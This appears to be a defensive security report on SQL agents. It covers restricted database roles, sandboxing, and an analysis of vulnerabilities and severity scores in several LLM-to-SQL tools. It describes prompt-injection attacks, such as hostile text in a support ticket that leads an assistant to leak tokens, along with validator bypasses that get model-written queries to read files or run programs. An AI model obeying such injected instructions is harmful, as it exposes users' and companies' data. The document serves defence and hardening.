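If a harmful query gets past the validator, a database role with few permissions can still stop it from reading server files, starting programs or changing data. The database checks the role's permissions when it carries out each operation, however the query is worded. Isolation restricts what the database process itself can reach, which limits the damage if an attacker also gets past the permissions. Neither measure protects data that the agent has permission to read.

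### Why the wording of a query doesn't matter

After parsing a query, PostgreSQL looks up every name in its own catalogue. A call to `pg_read_file` resolves to the same function entry even if the query puts quotation marks around the name or a comment after it. Before running the function, PostgreSQL checks whether the role has the EXECUTE permission on that entry, including when the call is inside an array or in the FROM clause.

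PostgreSQL's permission check also covers SQL that a validator doesn't inspect, such as a query passed as text to a permitted function that runs it. Similarly, when a COPY statement runs, PostgreSQL checks whether the role is a superuser or belongs to the predefined role for the kind of access requested.

A validator has to predict what a query will do, and most of the bypasses in Langroid, WeKnora and Postgres MCP Pro came from wrong predictions. A permission check doesn't depend on such predictions, but it can't distinguish a permitted read made for a manager from one made for an attacker.

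### A restricted role in PostgreSQL

Suppose the retailer with the 22-function allowlist now sets up a role for its sales agent. An administrator could run these commands, and arrange the password or other login method separately:

```sql
-- 1. A role with no special powers
CREATE ROLE sales_agent LOGIN NOSUPERUSER NOCREATEDB NOCREATEROLE
  NOREPLICATION NOBYPASSRLS CONNECTION LIMIT 10;

-- 2. Access to one database, without the right to create objects
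REVOKE CONNECT, TEMPORARY ON DATABASE sales FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE sales TO sales_agent;

-- 3. One view with the columns the agent needs
CREATE SCHEMA reporting;
CREATE VIEW reporting.orders AS
  SELECT order_date, region, amount FROM public.orders;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO sales_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.orders TO sales_agent;

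-- 4. No access to a custom function that loads a server file
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION public.refresh_price_list() FROM PUBLIC;

-- 5. Defaults and limits for each session
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET search_path = reporting;
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET statement_timeout = '15s';
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET temp_file_limit = '1GB';
ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

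The first command mostly spells out PostgreSQL's defaults, which makes a later mistake easier to notice. The commands deliberately don't add the role to `pg_read_server_files`, `pg_write_server_files` or `pg_execute_server_program`. Even `pg_read_all_data` would be a poor choice because it covers every table. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the permissions of predefined roles may change in future versions, so an administrator who uses one has to keep reading the release notes.

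The second group of commands removes permissions that PostgreSQL gives to PUBLIC, its name for all roles. According to begriffs open source's *Privileges*, a copy of a PostgreSQL manual page, only the owner or a superuser can use most kinds of new object until someone grants access. But by default, every role can connect to a new database, create temporary tables in it and call its functions. In databases that began on version 14 or earlier, every role can usually create objects in the `public` schema too. Other applications may depend on these defaults, so the administrator should check which ones do before revoking them. The agent can still connect to other databases on the same server unless the administrator revokes access to those too.

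The third group gives the agent a view instead of the table. The view contains only dates, regions and amounts. It reads the table with the permissions of the view's owner, so the agent needs no access to the table. A query through this role therefore can't return customers' names or addresses, and the sample rows given to the model can't include notes that customers typed into the order form.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If an administrator revokes EXECUTE on the function from `sales_agent` alone, PostgreSQL accepts the command, but the agent can still call the function. The blog post *checking your privileges* explains that REVOKE only removes a granted permission and doesn't record a prohibition. Every role has EXECUTE as long as PUBLIC holds it, so the administrator must revoke it from PUBLIC and then grant it to the roles that need it.

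The built-in file functions need no such command, because PostgreSQL already withholds them from PUBLIC. They still need an occasional review for forgotten grants, because version 14 replaced explicit superuser checks on these functions with the EXECUTE permission, as a user points out in a 2023 PostgreSQL mailing list thread.

### Limiting which rows the agent can see

The view hides columns but shows every region's orders. If each regional manager should see only one region, the administrator can add row-level security, a rule that PostgreSQL applies to every query on a table.

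According to PostgreSQL's manual, row-level security does not apply to superusers or roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute, and it applies to a table's owner only if the owner opts in. If an application creates its own tables and then lets an agent use the same role, row-level security therefore won't restrict the agent's access to those tables by default.

A view normally uses its owner's permissions, so it can also bypass row rules if the owner is exempt from them. An administrator who wants to limit both rows and columns can mark the view `security_invoker`, which makes PostgreSQL apply the permissions and row rules of the user running the query, and then grant the agent SELECT on only the necessary columns of the underlying table.

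The rule also needs a trustworthy way to identify the user. Many web applications store the current customer's number in a session setting, and the rule compares each row with that number. This is safe while developers write all the SQL, but not when an agent writes it, because any role can change such a setting. Crunchy Data's *System Administration Functions* describes how `set_config` changes a setting for the rest of the session, and a SELECT can call it. A model following an attacker's instructions could switch to another customer's number and then run an ordinary query.

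A safer rule depends on which role logged in, with a separate role for each manager or customer. The agent can't switch roles from SQL unless someone has made its role a member of another one. But users can no longer share a pool of open connections, which matters for a service with thousands of customers.

### The bypasses against this role

The next table assumes that the validator has failed and that the agent connects as `sales_agent`.

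| How the query got through | Earlier example | What the role prevents | What would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The validator's list missed a function | `pg_read_file` in Langroid 0.63.0 | Reading the file | Functions open to every role, such as `set_config` |
| The list missed a type of statement | COPY in Amazon's server | Reading or writing server files and starting programs | Copying permitted rows over the agent's own connection |
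| The query used an alternative spelling | Quotation marks and comments in Langroid 0.64.0 | The same operations as with the usual spelling | Any permitted operation that the validator was supposed to block |
| The validator skipped a node | Arrays in WeKnora; the FROM clause in Postgres MCP Pro | Calling a function without permission | Calling a permitted function, including one with an undiscovered bug |
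| The query contained stacked statements | Anthropic's PostgreSQL server; pgAdmin | Changing stored data, even after the query ends its read-only transaction | More reads of permitted data; changed session settings |

None of the demonstrated attacks on server files or programs would have worked with this role, because they all relied on permissions it lacks. The role would have stopped these attacks much better than any of the validators did, without requiring the administrator to anticipate bypasses that use arrays or backslashes.

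The role does less against some smaller attacks. In ExecuteAutomation's server, the administrator would have to revoke `pg_terminate_backend` from PUBLIC or give each user a separate role to stop one user's query from closing another's connection. Table permissions alone could not have stopped WeKnora from exposing other customers' messages, because the agent had a legitimate reason to read those tables. Row-level security could have kept each customer's messages separate.

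### SQL Server: a low-privilege login matters more than disabled features

SQL Server distinguishes between a login, which can connect to the server, and a user, which holds permissions inside one database. A safe login for an agent belongs to neither `sysadmin` nor `bulkadmin`, the server role that allows bulk file operations. Its user needs only SELECT on a schema of views, much like the PostgreSQL role. Unlike PostgreSQL, SQL Server also has a DENY command, which normally overrides permissions from other roles but doesn't restrict a `sysadmin`.

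Dangerous features such as xp_cmdshell should stay off. Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell server configuration option* advises against using the procedure in new code but notes that some older applications need it. If one of those applications shares a server with the agent, moving the agent's data to another server is safer than relying on permissions alone.

There is some disagreement about how much disabling `xp_cmdshell` achieves. Kelley argues in *Is disabling xp_cmdshell in SQL Server really secure* that it brings no real security benefit, because an administrator can turn it back on. Administrators can also start programs through SQL Server Agent, the built-in job scheduler, or through SQLCLR, which runs compiled code inside the database. Kelley leaves `xp_cmdshell` off mainly to avoid questions from auditors.

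Kelley is right about an agent that connects as `sysadmin`. For an ordinary login, the switch still helps a little because a mistaken grant is harmless until an administrator turns the feature on. Turning it on also leaves an entry in the server's log that someone might notice. But an administrator with limited time should secure the login first.

Programs started by xp_cmdshell have the same rights as the Windows account that runs the server, according to Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (Transact-SQL)*. If that account is an administrator of the whole Windows network, as happens in old installations, one query could affect far more than the database.

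### SQLite: the application has to set the limits

SQLite has no roles, so the developer has to restrict the connection itself. This Python example opens the database file read-only and permits four functions on one table:

```python
import sqlite3

TABLES = {"orders"}
FUNCTIONS = {"sum", "count", "avg", "round"}

def authorizer(action, arg1, arg2, database, source):
    allowed = (
        action == sqlite3.SQLITE_SELECT
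        or (action == sqlite3.SQLITE_READ and arg1 in TABLES)
        or (action == sqlite3.SQLITE_FUNCTION and arg2 in FUNCTIONS)
    )
    return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK if allowed else sqlite3.SQLITE_DENY

db = sqlite3.connect("file:sales.db?mode=ro", uri=True)
db.setconfig(sqlite3.SQLITE_DBCONFIG_DEFENSIVE, True)
db.setlimit(sqlite3.SQLITE_LIMIT_ATTACHED, 0)
db.set_authorizer(authorizer)
```

The authorizer is the closest thing SQLite has to a permission system. It is a function in the application that SQLite calls while compiling a statement, once for each action the statement would take, such as reading a column or calling a function. The authorizer can allow or reject each action, or have SQLite return an empty value in place of a column, which lets a query run without revealing data such as customers' phone numbers.

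This example is an allowlist, but it avoids most of the problems that affected the validators. SQLite's own compiler interprets the query, so there is no second parser that could interpret it differently, and the developer doesn't have to search the parse tree. An authorizer applies to only one connection, so an application that opens several has to register it on each one, which developers can overlook.

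The other settings come from SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts*, a page of advice for applications that accept untrusted SQL. The defensive flag stops an attacker from using ordinary SQL to corrupt the database file. Setting the limit on attached databases to zero disables ATTACH. This helps even with a read-only connection, because opening one file read-only doesn't necessarily stop a query from attaching another. Extension loading stays off because the code never turns it on.

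The same page suggests much lower limits on the size and complexity of queries. For instance, it would reduce the maximum length of a statement from a billion bytes to 100,000, and the maximum depth of an expression from 1,000 levels to 10. The length limit would hardly ever affect a sales agent, but the depth limit might, because models often write nested expressions. A developer should test it on real questions. SQLite can also call a "progress handler" at intervals during a query, which lets the application stop a statement that has run too long. Memory has a separate limit.

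SQLite's developers describe these steps as an extra layer of defence and say that applications can safely handle hostile input without them. Their claim is about SQLite's code, which they test heavily against malformed input. It doesn't cover a query that opens the wrong file through a feature working as intended.

The agent's SQL should run in a separate process, under an operating system account that can read one database file and little else. The main application sends that process a query and receives rows. An attacker who compromises the process doesn't automatically get the API keys and source code that the main application can read.

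### Containers, networks and replicas

A container gives a program its own restricted view of the machine's files and processes. If an attacker starts a program through a database in a container, the program can normally access only what the container holds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DB-GPT's container protected its host this way. But the container still holds the whole database and any passwords the developer passed to it at startup. It also shares the host's operating system kernel, so it is a weaker barrier than a separate virtual machine. It is hardly a barrier at all if the developer has given it access to the host's folders or to the software that controls other containers.

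Network rules can limit what an attacker does next. A database server has to accept connections from the agent, but it rarely needs to open many connections beyond those for backups and updates. Blocking the rest makes it harder for a hostile program to download tools or send files out, and stops many database functions from contacting other servers. On a cloud machine, the rules should also restrict access to the internal address that supplies temporary credentials to its programs. Network rules won't stop stolen rows from leaving through the agent's answer, because that connection has to stay open.

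A read replica is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the first. A PostgreSQL replica rejects all writes to its tables, and an ordinary role can't turn this off from SQL, so an attacker can't get around it by stacking statements. Heavy queries also slow down the replica instead of the shop's checkout. But an ordinary PostgreSQL replica copies every table and role, and a superuser can still read files on the replica's server and use COPY to start programs there.

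A partial copy of the data protects more. A company could copy three columns of the orders table into a small database each night and let the agent use only that database. An attacker who took it over completely would get only dates, regions and amounts. The figures may be a day old, but that hardly matters for a question about last quarter.

### Stealing data the role may read

In a 2025 Supabase demonstration, hostile text in a support ticket could make a developer's coding assistant reveal private data without performing any forbidden operation. Willison (2025) reports in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the assistant connected as `service_role`, which ignores row-level security. It could therefore read a table of integration tokens, the keys that let an application use other services, and post them in the ticket as a new message for the attacker to read.

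Supabase replied that September that its row-level security had worked as designed, but the server had run with higher privileges. It also said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. The first point is correct, and it shows that enabling row-level security doesn't establish that data is protected until someone checks which role the agent uses. The lack of known losses is weaker evidence, because this kind of theft looks like ordinary use in the database's logs.

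A narrow role would have blocked this version of the attack at two points. A role with access only to the tickets could not have read the tokens, and without INSERT permission it could not have posted a reply. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration, which prevents the assistant from sending data back to the attacker through the database. He still considered the remaining risk enormous. An assistant that can also send email or fetch web pages can pass data on that way, and an attacker who is using the chat window can read the answer there.

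Supabase's developers had also tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions in the data. They tested this on less capable models, which they expected to be easier to fool, and experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company now advises people never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records a business runs on) and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

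That advice is good for a developer who is building an application, but it doesn't help the sales manager, who needs the real figures. For a SQL agent that answers business questions, the practical version is to identify the columns that would be harmful if a stranger read all of them, and deny the agent access to them.

### Slow queries and changed settings

A role that can only read one view can still overload the server. Suppose the view lists a million orders and a model writes a query that joins it to itself without a condition, which can happen by accident. The database has to produce 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 10¹² combinations. At ten million a second, that takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

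The 15-second limit in the configuration would stop the accident but not an attacker, because a role can change its own `statement_timeout`, just as it can override the read-only default. The application should therefore keep its own timer and cancel slow queries from outside the session. The limit on temporary files is harder to bypass, since only a superuser or a role with a specific grant can change it. The limit of ten connections would also still apply to an attacker.

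A setting changed by one user's query can remain in force for the next user if both share a connection, as Datadog's researchers found with Anthropic's server. Opening a new connection for each question prevents this but adds a few milliseconds.

### Functions that run with their owner's permissions

A PostgreSQL function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions rather than the caller's. For example, one could let a clerk reset a single customer's password without giving the clerk access to the password table. Such a function is dangerous if a superuser owns it and its code doesn't check its input carefully.

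PostgreSQL lets every role call new functions by default. In *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?* (Lane and Morland, 2022), PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane said that ordinary functions raise no security concern because they do nothing that callers couldn't do themselves. He considered SECURITY DEFINER functions the exception and recommended setting their permissions in the same transaction that creates them, so that no other role can call them before the permissions are set. He thought the default was unlikely to change because changing it would break existing backups.

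Functions in untrusted languages such as PL/Python are another exception, even if nobody marked them SECURITY DEFINER. An administrator can list both kinds with one query:

```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure, l.lanname, p.prosecdef
FROM pg_proc p JOIN pg_language l ON l.oid = p.prolang
WHERE has_function_privilege('sales_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE')
  AND (p.prosecdef
       OR NOT (l.lanpltrusted OR l.lanname IN ('internal', 'c')));
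```

The list may be empty on a small database. The administrator should review every function on it before the agent goes live. The second condition skips ordinary functions written in C, including the built-in file functions, so the administrator has to check for grants on those separately.

### Flaws in the database itself

Flaws in the code that enforces database permissions can weaken the protection they provide. PostgreSQL fixed 28 vulnerabilities in August (PostgreSQL, 2026) and another 52 on November 12 (PostgreSQL, 2026). According to Le Monde Informatique's *PostgreSQL corrige 52 failles, dont une vieille de 22 ans* (2026), 32 of the November flaws scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and one had been in the code for 22 years.

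Several of these flaws weaken the setup described above. *CVE-2026-6460* (Bailey, 2026) describes one that let any user who could create objects run code as the operating system account behind PostgreSQL. The restricted role can't create tables, even temporary ones, and this flaw is a good reason to revoke those default privileges before anyone knows of a specific danger. Another flaw let a role append to files on the server through `dblink`. A third let a user remove some row-level security rules from someone else's tables. In a more minor flaw, PostgreSQL didn't check the EXECUTE permission during some data type conversions, the same sort of oversight that the validators' developers had made.

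Two flaws in text search functions are more worrying for SQL agents. The one in `tsvector_delete` could let an attacker with an ordinary account run code on the server, and the one in `ts_rank_cd` might also allow this. Permissions limit the damage from most validator mistakes, but the restricted role would not have helped here, because by default every role can call these functions from a SELECT. The retailer's allowlist of 22 functions would have blocked both, because neither is on it.

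Installing updates promptly is the main remedy. Bailey reports that for this update, administrators must also rebuild extensions written in C. Version 14 received its last update in November, so anyone still using it will get no fixes for flaws found later.

A permission can also allow more than its designers intended. PostgreSQL's developers withdrew MAINTAIN, a new permission for routine maintenance, from version 16 because a role might have used it to gain the table owner's rights. They restored it after restricting how maintenance commands look up names. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need permissions like this.

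### Why teams still connect agents with powerful roles

Creating the restricted role takes 13 short commands, and AWS calls this kind of role "the strongest control" against the flaw in its own server. Yet the advisories repeatedly describe agents that can connect as a superuser. This is partly due to ignorance, but there are also practical reasons.

People usually use the administrator role because a new database comes with an administrator account, tutorials use it, and everything works the first time. Supabase's reply acknowledges that many of its customers build software by giving instructions to an AI and have no separate test database. The author first objected to the demonstration's setup, then accepted that people do work this way. These customers have no security team to reject such a setup.

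Narrow permissions also keep causing small failures. When the retailer adds a table of returns, the agent can't read it until someone extends the role's permissions, and the manager may get a vague answer instead of a clear error. PostgreSQL can avoid this by automatically granting access to future tables in a schema, but that also exposes a table of salaries if someone creates it there. Under a deadline, many people will grant access to everything and plan to narrow it later.

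Some agents need more access. One that tunes a database, for example, has to see which queries are slow and may have to create indexes. Even then, it rarely needs a superuser role, because `pg_monitor` gives access to most of the statistics. A company can also use two agents, one with a narrow role for everyone's questions and another for administrators, who approve each change. The administrators' agent should never read text that customers wrote.

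A SQL agent could run one query at startup to check whether its role is a superuser or belongs to one of the dangerous predefined roles, and refuse to start if so. PostgreSQL has long refused to run under the operating system's root account, and administrators have adapted to that restriction.

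## How common and how serious are these flaws, and who is responsible for fixing them?

Harmful SQL written by a model accounts for few of the published vulnerabilities in AI software, but when a tester examined 19 SQL tools advertised as read-only, 18 had a weakness. The severity of such a flaw depends mostly on the permissions of the agent's database role, and there is little evidence about how often agents use a role with broad permissions. The public records for two of the best-documented flaws list no real attacks, although an attack of this kind would be easy to miss. Developers of SQL agents should fix unsafe defaults and restrictions that don't work as advertised, but only the people who install an agent can choose its database role.

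### Few published flaws, but many vulnerable products

Three recent studies count flaws in AI software in different ways. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the published vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts security advisories on GitHub by type of weakness. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) introduces a program that searches source code for places where a model's output reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query.

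| Study | What the researchers counted | Involving SQL or similar queries | Involving code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 41 vulnerabilities that require a model | 7 | 20 |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories that mention language models | 11 | 24 |
| He and colleagues | 101 risky paths in 75 projects | 1 | 74, including system commands |

Ma's team began with 230 open-source AI components listed by a bug bounty platform, a service that pays people to report flaws. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in those components and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers then worked out by hand how each attack proceeds and discarded 2,772 as unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 form the LiLCVE dataset. In 75, the flaw is in an AI system but the attacker doesn't need the model. The other 41 require the model to do something, and in seven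 of these it writes a harmful query.

Those seven are 17% of the 41, but only 0.24% of the 2,888 the team started with. The dataset ends in 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 flaws in Langroid, WeKnora or Amazon's servers.

The GitHub figure is less useful than it looks because its 11 SQL injection advisories include ordinary SQL injection in products that happen to contain a model. Shifat's team checked a random sample of 100 advisories for risks specific to AI and found prompt injection in 18. At most three of those 18 also involved SQL injection.

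A team led by He scanned 4,772 popular Python projects and found only one path from a model to a SQL query. That is probably an undercount, since their program detected only four of the seven known SQL flaws they tested it on. The program also raises false alarms. The team reported 40 problems, and developers had confirmed seven by the time of publication.

CVE counts are also likely to be low because a SQL agent that runs any query may be doing what its developers intended, and it gets a CVE only when somebody decides that this behaviour is wrong. Langroid's agent ran unchecked SQL for a long time before that happened.

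Counts of published flaws are also a poor guide to how likely a particular product is to have one. In a talk on September 24, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) reported finding weaknesses in 18 of the 19 "read-only" SQL MCP servers examined, within 30 minutes each. The sample is small, and a tester may be drawn to products that look weak. Even so, a developer who picks such a server today should assume that its read-only mode can fail.

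An earlier count, from July, was 14 servers. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarises the causes as incomplete blocklists, checks that let several statements through, and tool arguments pasted directly into SQL. The affected products included the official server for MariaDB, a database closely related to MySQL. Vivek, whose company sells a hosted alternative, also reports that Hildebrand reached remote code execution on PostgreSQL in at least one case. Most of the weaknesses may be less severe. The examples in Hildebrand's summary are of a customer service chatbot changing product prices or users' passwords.

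### SQLBot ran whatever the model wrote

SQLBot is an application that turns questions into SQL. According to the security company Rapid7, versions up to 1.7.0 inserted the user's question into the prompt, extracted the SQL from the model's reply and ran it without filtering or validating it. A logged-in user could therefore steer the model into writing any statement. If SQLBot was connected to PostgreSQL under a powerful enough role, the user could run programs on the database server through COPY. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-33324.

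Rapid7 also criticises SQLBot for putting the question into the prompt without filtering it. That seems a less serious fault, because every SQL agent has to show the model the question, and no known filter reliably removes hostile instructions. SQLBot's developers had much more control over how SQLBot handled the SQL that the model generated.

The login requirement reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a company where every employee has an account, one stolen password would be enough for an attacker. The accounts also give employees a way to send SQL to the server, which few of them would otherwise have.

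### Why the same flaw gets different scores

Many organisations decide which flaws to patch first by their scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which run from 0 to 10. A formula calculates each score from a scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions, and two scorers can disagree widely. For CVE-2026-22687, the flaw in WeKnora's first validator, GCVE's *WeKnora vulnerable to SQL Injection* (2026) lists a score of 5.6 from GitHub and 9.8 from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

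Both scorers agreed that an attacker could work over a network, without an account and without help from a victim. They disagreed about everything else that affected the score:

| Question | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| How complex is the attack? | High | Low |
| How much private data could it expose? | Low | High |
| How much could it alter? | Low | High |
| How much could it disrupt the service? | Low | High |
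| Points for ease of attack | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Points for damage | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score | 5.6 (medium) | 9.8 (critical) |

For a flaw of this kind, CVSS adds the two sets of points. The points for damage come from

6.42 × (1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *a*))

where *c*, *i* and *a* stand for exposure, alteration and disruption. A "low" answer counts as 0.22 and a "high" answer as 0.56. GitHub's three low answers give 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³), or about 3.4, and NVD's three high answers give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9.

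If a third scorer accepted NVD's view of the damage but GitHub's view that the attack is complex, the score would be 2.2 + 5.9 = 8.1. Changing the complexity rating alone would move the flaw from "critical" to "high". That rating is hard to settle for a SQL agent because the attacker has to get a model to follow the injected instructions. This may take one attempt or many, depending on the model, and CVSS has no metric for it.

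GitHub's low rating for exposure is difficult to defend, since the flaw let attackers read other customers' data. NVD's high ratings for alteration and disruption make sense if WeKnora connects as a superuser, but much less if it connects under a role with limited privileges. The CVSS rules favour the higher ratings, because scorers are meant to assume that the product is set up in whatever way the attack requires. A flaw can therefore score 9.8 even if only a few installations are exposed to damage that severe.

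The person who reported CVE-2026-54760, the bypass of Langroid's second filter, rated its severity high and "not Critical", while OSV lists it as critical, with a score of 9.3. The reporter reasoned that it let an attacker read server files under the same conditions as the previous flaw, which was rated high. The official score also assumes that the attacker could alter data and disrupt the service, which the reporter's tests did not show.

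The flaw in Postgres MCP Pro exposes the same file-reading function, and OffSeq lists its score as 9.2. Whoever scored it assumed that an attack would not alter or disrupt anything, but counted the exposure of data belonging to other systems. So two very similar flaws got almost the same score for different reasons. Anyone deciding how urgently to act would learn more from the agent's database role than from the score.

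Ma and colleagues found that 51% of the vulnerabilities that require a model were critical, a larger share than among other flaws in AI systems. The paper's abstract puts the difference at 15.5 percentage points and its main text at 28.8, so only the direction is reliable. The scoring rules may explain part of the difference, because flaws that let an attacker run code score highly even if the permissions they need are rare.

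### How often do agents have a powerful role?

There is little evidence on how often database agents connect with administrator accounts. In *Submit #836490*, a report of a flaw in a MySQL MCP server, BlackBird_BB (2026) asserts that typical installations connect as root, MySQL's administrator account, but this is one researcher's impression, without figures. The demonstrations against Langroid and Postgres MCP Pro also used a superuser, but researchers choose such a role to show the worst outcome, so their tests aren't evidence of what companies do.

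A survey of how many agents log in to their databases as an administrator would be fairly easy. A hosting company could count them among its customers, or a framework's developers could ask their users. Until someone does this, any estimate of how many servers a stranger could take over is a guess.

A narrow role also protects less on a server with unpatched bugs. *MySQL ошиблась всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE* (Antipov, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company depthfirst found dangerous bugs in Oracle, PostgreSQL and MySQL, and reproduced an attack on the ClickHouse database. An account with almost no rights may be enough to take over a server. The Oracle attack needs no login, according to *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (The Hacker News, 2026), which reported no attacks using any of these methods.

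SQL agents make bugs like these more serious. A company might reasonably put off an update if only ten trusted analysts have database accounts. If it then connects a public chatbot to the same database, anyone who can get the model to write the right query can exploit the bug.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

The records for the two flaws discussed above list no known attacks. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a public demonstration of the WeKnora flaw but no attacks using it. OffSeq's own sensors had detected no attack traffic for the Postgres MCP Pro flaw by December 2, and OffSeq found no ready-made attack code for it in two widely used collections.

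Both flaws have low odds of being exploited, according to a statistical forecast called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Its September estimate was a 0.39% chance that somebody would exploit the WeKnora flaw within 30 days, or about 4.6% over a year if that chance stayed constant. Its December estimate for the Postgres MCP Pro flaw was 0.3%.

OffSeq warns that a missing record "is not evidence of safety", and this is especially true for SQL agents. An attack can arrive as an ordinary chat message or product review, and the harmful query comes from the agent's own account. Sensors that monitor the internet for known attack traffic would not detect a message typed into a company's internal chatbot. The lack of ready-made attack code is also little reassurance, because an attacker mainly needs to write a persuasive message.

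Still, the lack of reports is some evidence that criminals are not taking over database servers through SQL agents in large numbers. If they were, some victims would probably have traced the damage back to the agent by now. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against quiet data theft, which victims might never notice.

Attackers know how to get from SQL to the operating system. *Oracle SQL Injection Attack Enables Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Huntress into attackers who used classical SQL injection, with no AI agent involved, to run commands and steal credentials. An agent with a powerful database role would give such attackers another way to deliver the same kind of SQL.

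### What should the agent's developers fix?

The disagreement over who is responsible goes back at least to 2023, when CVE-2023-36189 classified LangChain's SQL chain as vulnerable to SQL injection. The chain existed to run SQL that a model had written, so its developers could fairly say that it worked as designed. They moved it to a package for experimental code and warned users to connect with credentials that had narrow permissions. LangChain's current tutorial gives similar advice.

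Warnings did not settle the matter. He and colleagues list six more flaws of this type, five of them in two other frameworks, LlamaIndex and Vanna. The main argument for making framework developers responsible is that a safe default protects people who never read the manual. Suppose 5,000 companies use a framework and one in ten connects it to the database as a superuser. A version that would not start with such a role would protect those 500 companies as they upgraded, while a warning would protect only the ones whose staff noticed it and acted.

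Developers are also responsible for providing the protections they promise. AWS was right to patch the flaw in its MySQL server, because customers can't repair a read-only mode that lets writes through. Its bulletin on the flaw points out that customers install the software and control the permissions of its database account, and a customer who grants too much does share the blame for the result.

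CVE-2024-12911, one of the flaws in LiLCVE, let SQL written by a model create files through SQLite's ATTACH statement. Ma's team asked an AI agent to repair it. The agent's fix searched queries for dangerous words, so it also blocked harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authorizer instead, so SQLite itself blocked the operation.

Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair agent and model, and none correctly repaired more than two of the seven query flaws. The models they tested included GPT-5.2-Codex, and the newer ones released since may do better. The results still suggest that developers should test an automatic repair against both new attacks and ordinary questions before releasing it.

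### What is left to the people who install it?

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications has separate entries for two relevant mistakes. "Improper output handling" means using a model's output without checking it, which is mainly the developer's concern. "Excessive agency" includes giving a model too many permissions. With a SQL agent, whoever sets up the database account usually decides those permissions. In the sample that Shifat and colleagues labelled, 13 of the 18 advisories involving prompt injection also involved at least one of these mistakes. So in most of these cases, someone could have limited the harm without making the model harder to fool.

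Sometimes a flaw has no fix, and only the person who installed the software can act. George Chen reported the flaw in Postgres MCP Pro on June 6, according to Forkast, and six months later users still had no fixed version. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time.

A developer may also decline to fix a flaw. Akamai found that a database MCP project from Alibaba exposed data without requiring authentication, a flaw now registered as CVE-2026-9680. According to PolicyLayer, anyone who could reach the tool could obtain the names and structure of tables. Akamai reported the flaw in November 2025, Alibaba answered that it was not applicable for a fix, and Akamai then took it to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities. Table names are less sensitive than customers' records, but they help an attacker write a working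 query. Users can protect themselves by blocking outside access to the tool.

Choosing a restricted role is a reasonable responsibility for a company with a database administrator, but less so for people like the Supabase customers who build software by instructing an AI. For them, the framework's developers or the hosting company should create the restricted role automatically and make the powerful one hard to select.

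### What can the makers of databases do?

PostgreSQL's developers have a good case for calling a superuser's ability to run programs an intended feature. If an agent's developer passes a stranger's request to a superuser account, PostgreSQL can't distinguish it from a command the administrator meant to run.

Database makers could still make safe choices easier, for instance by offering a ready-made agent role that can only read chosen tables. They are also fully responsible for bugs that let an ordinary account exceed its permissions, such as those depthfirst found. A framework's developers can't fix these bugs, and even an administrator who has set every permission correctly has to wait for the database maker's update and then install it.
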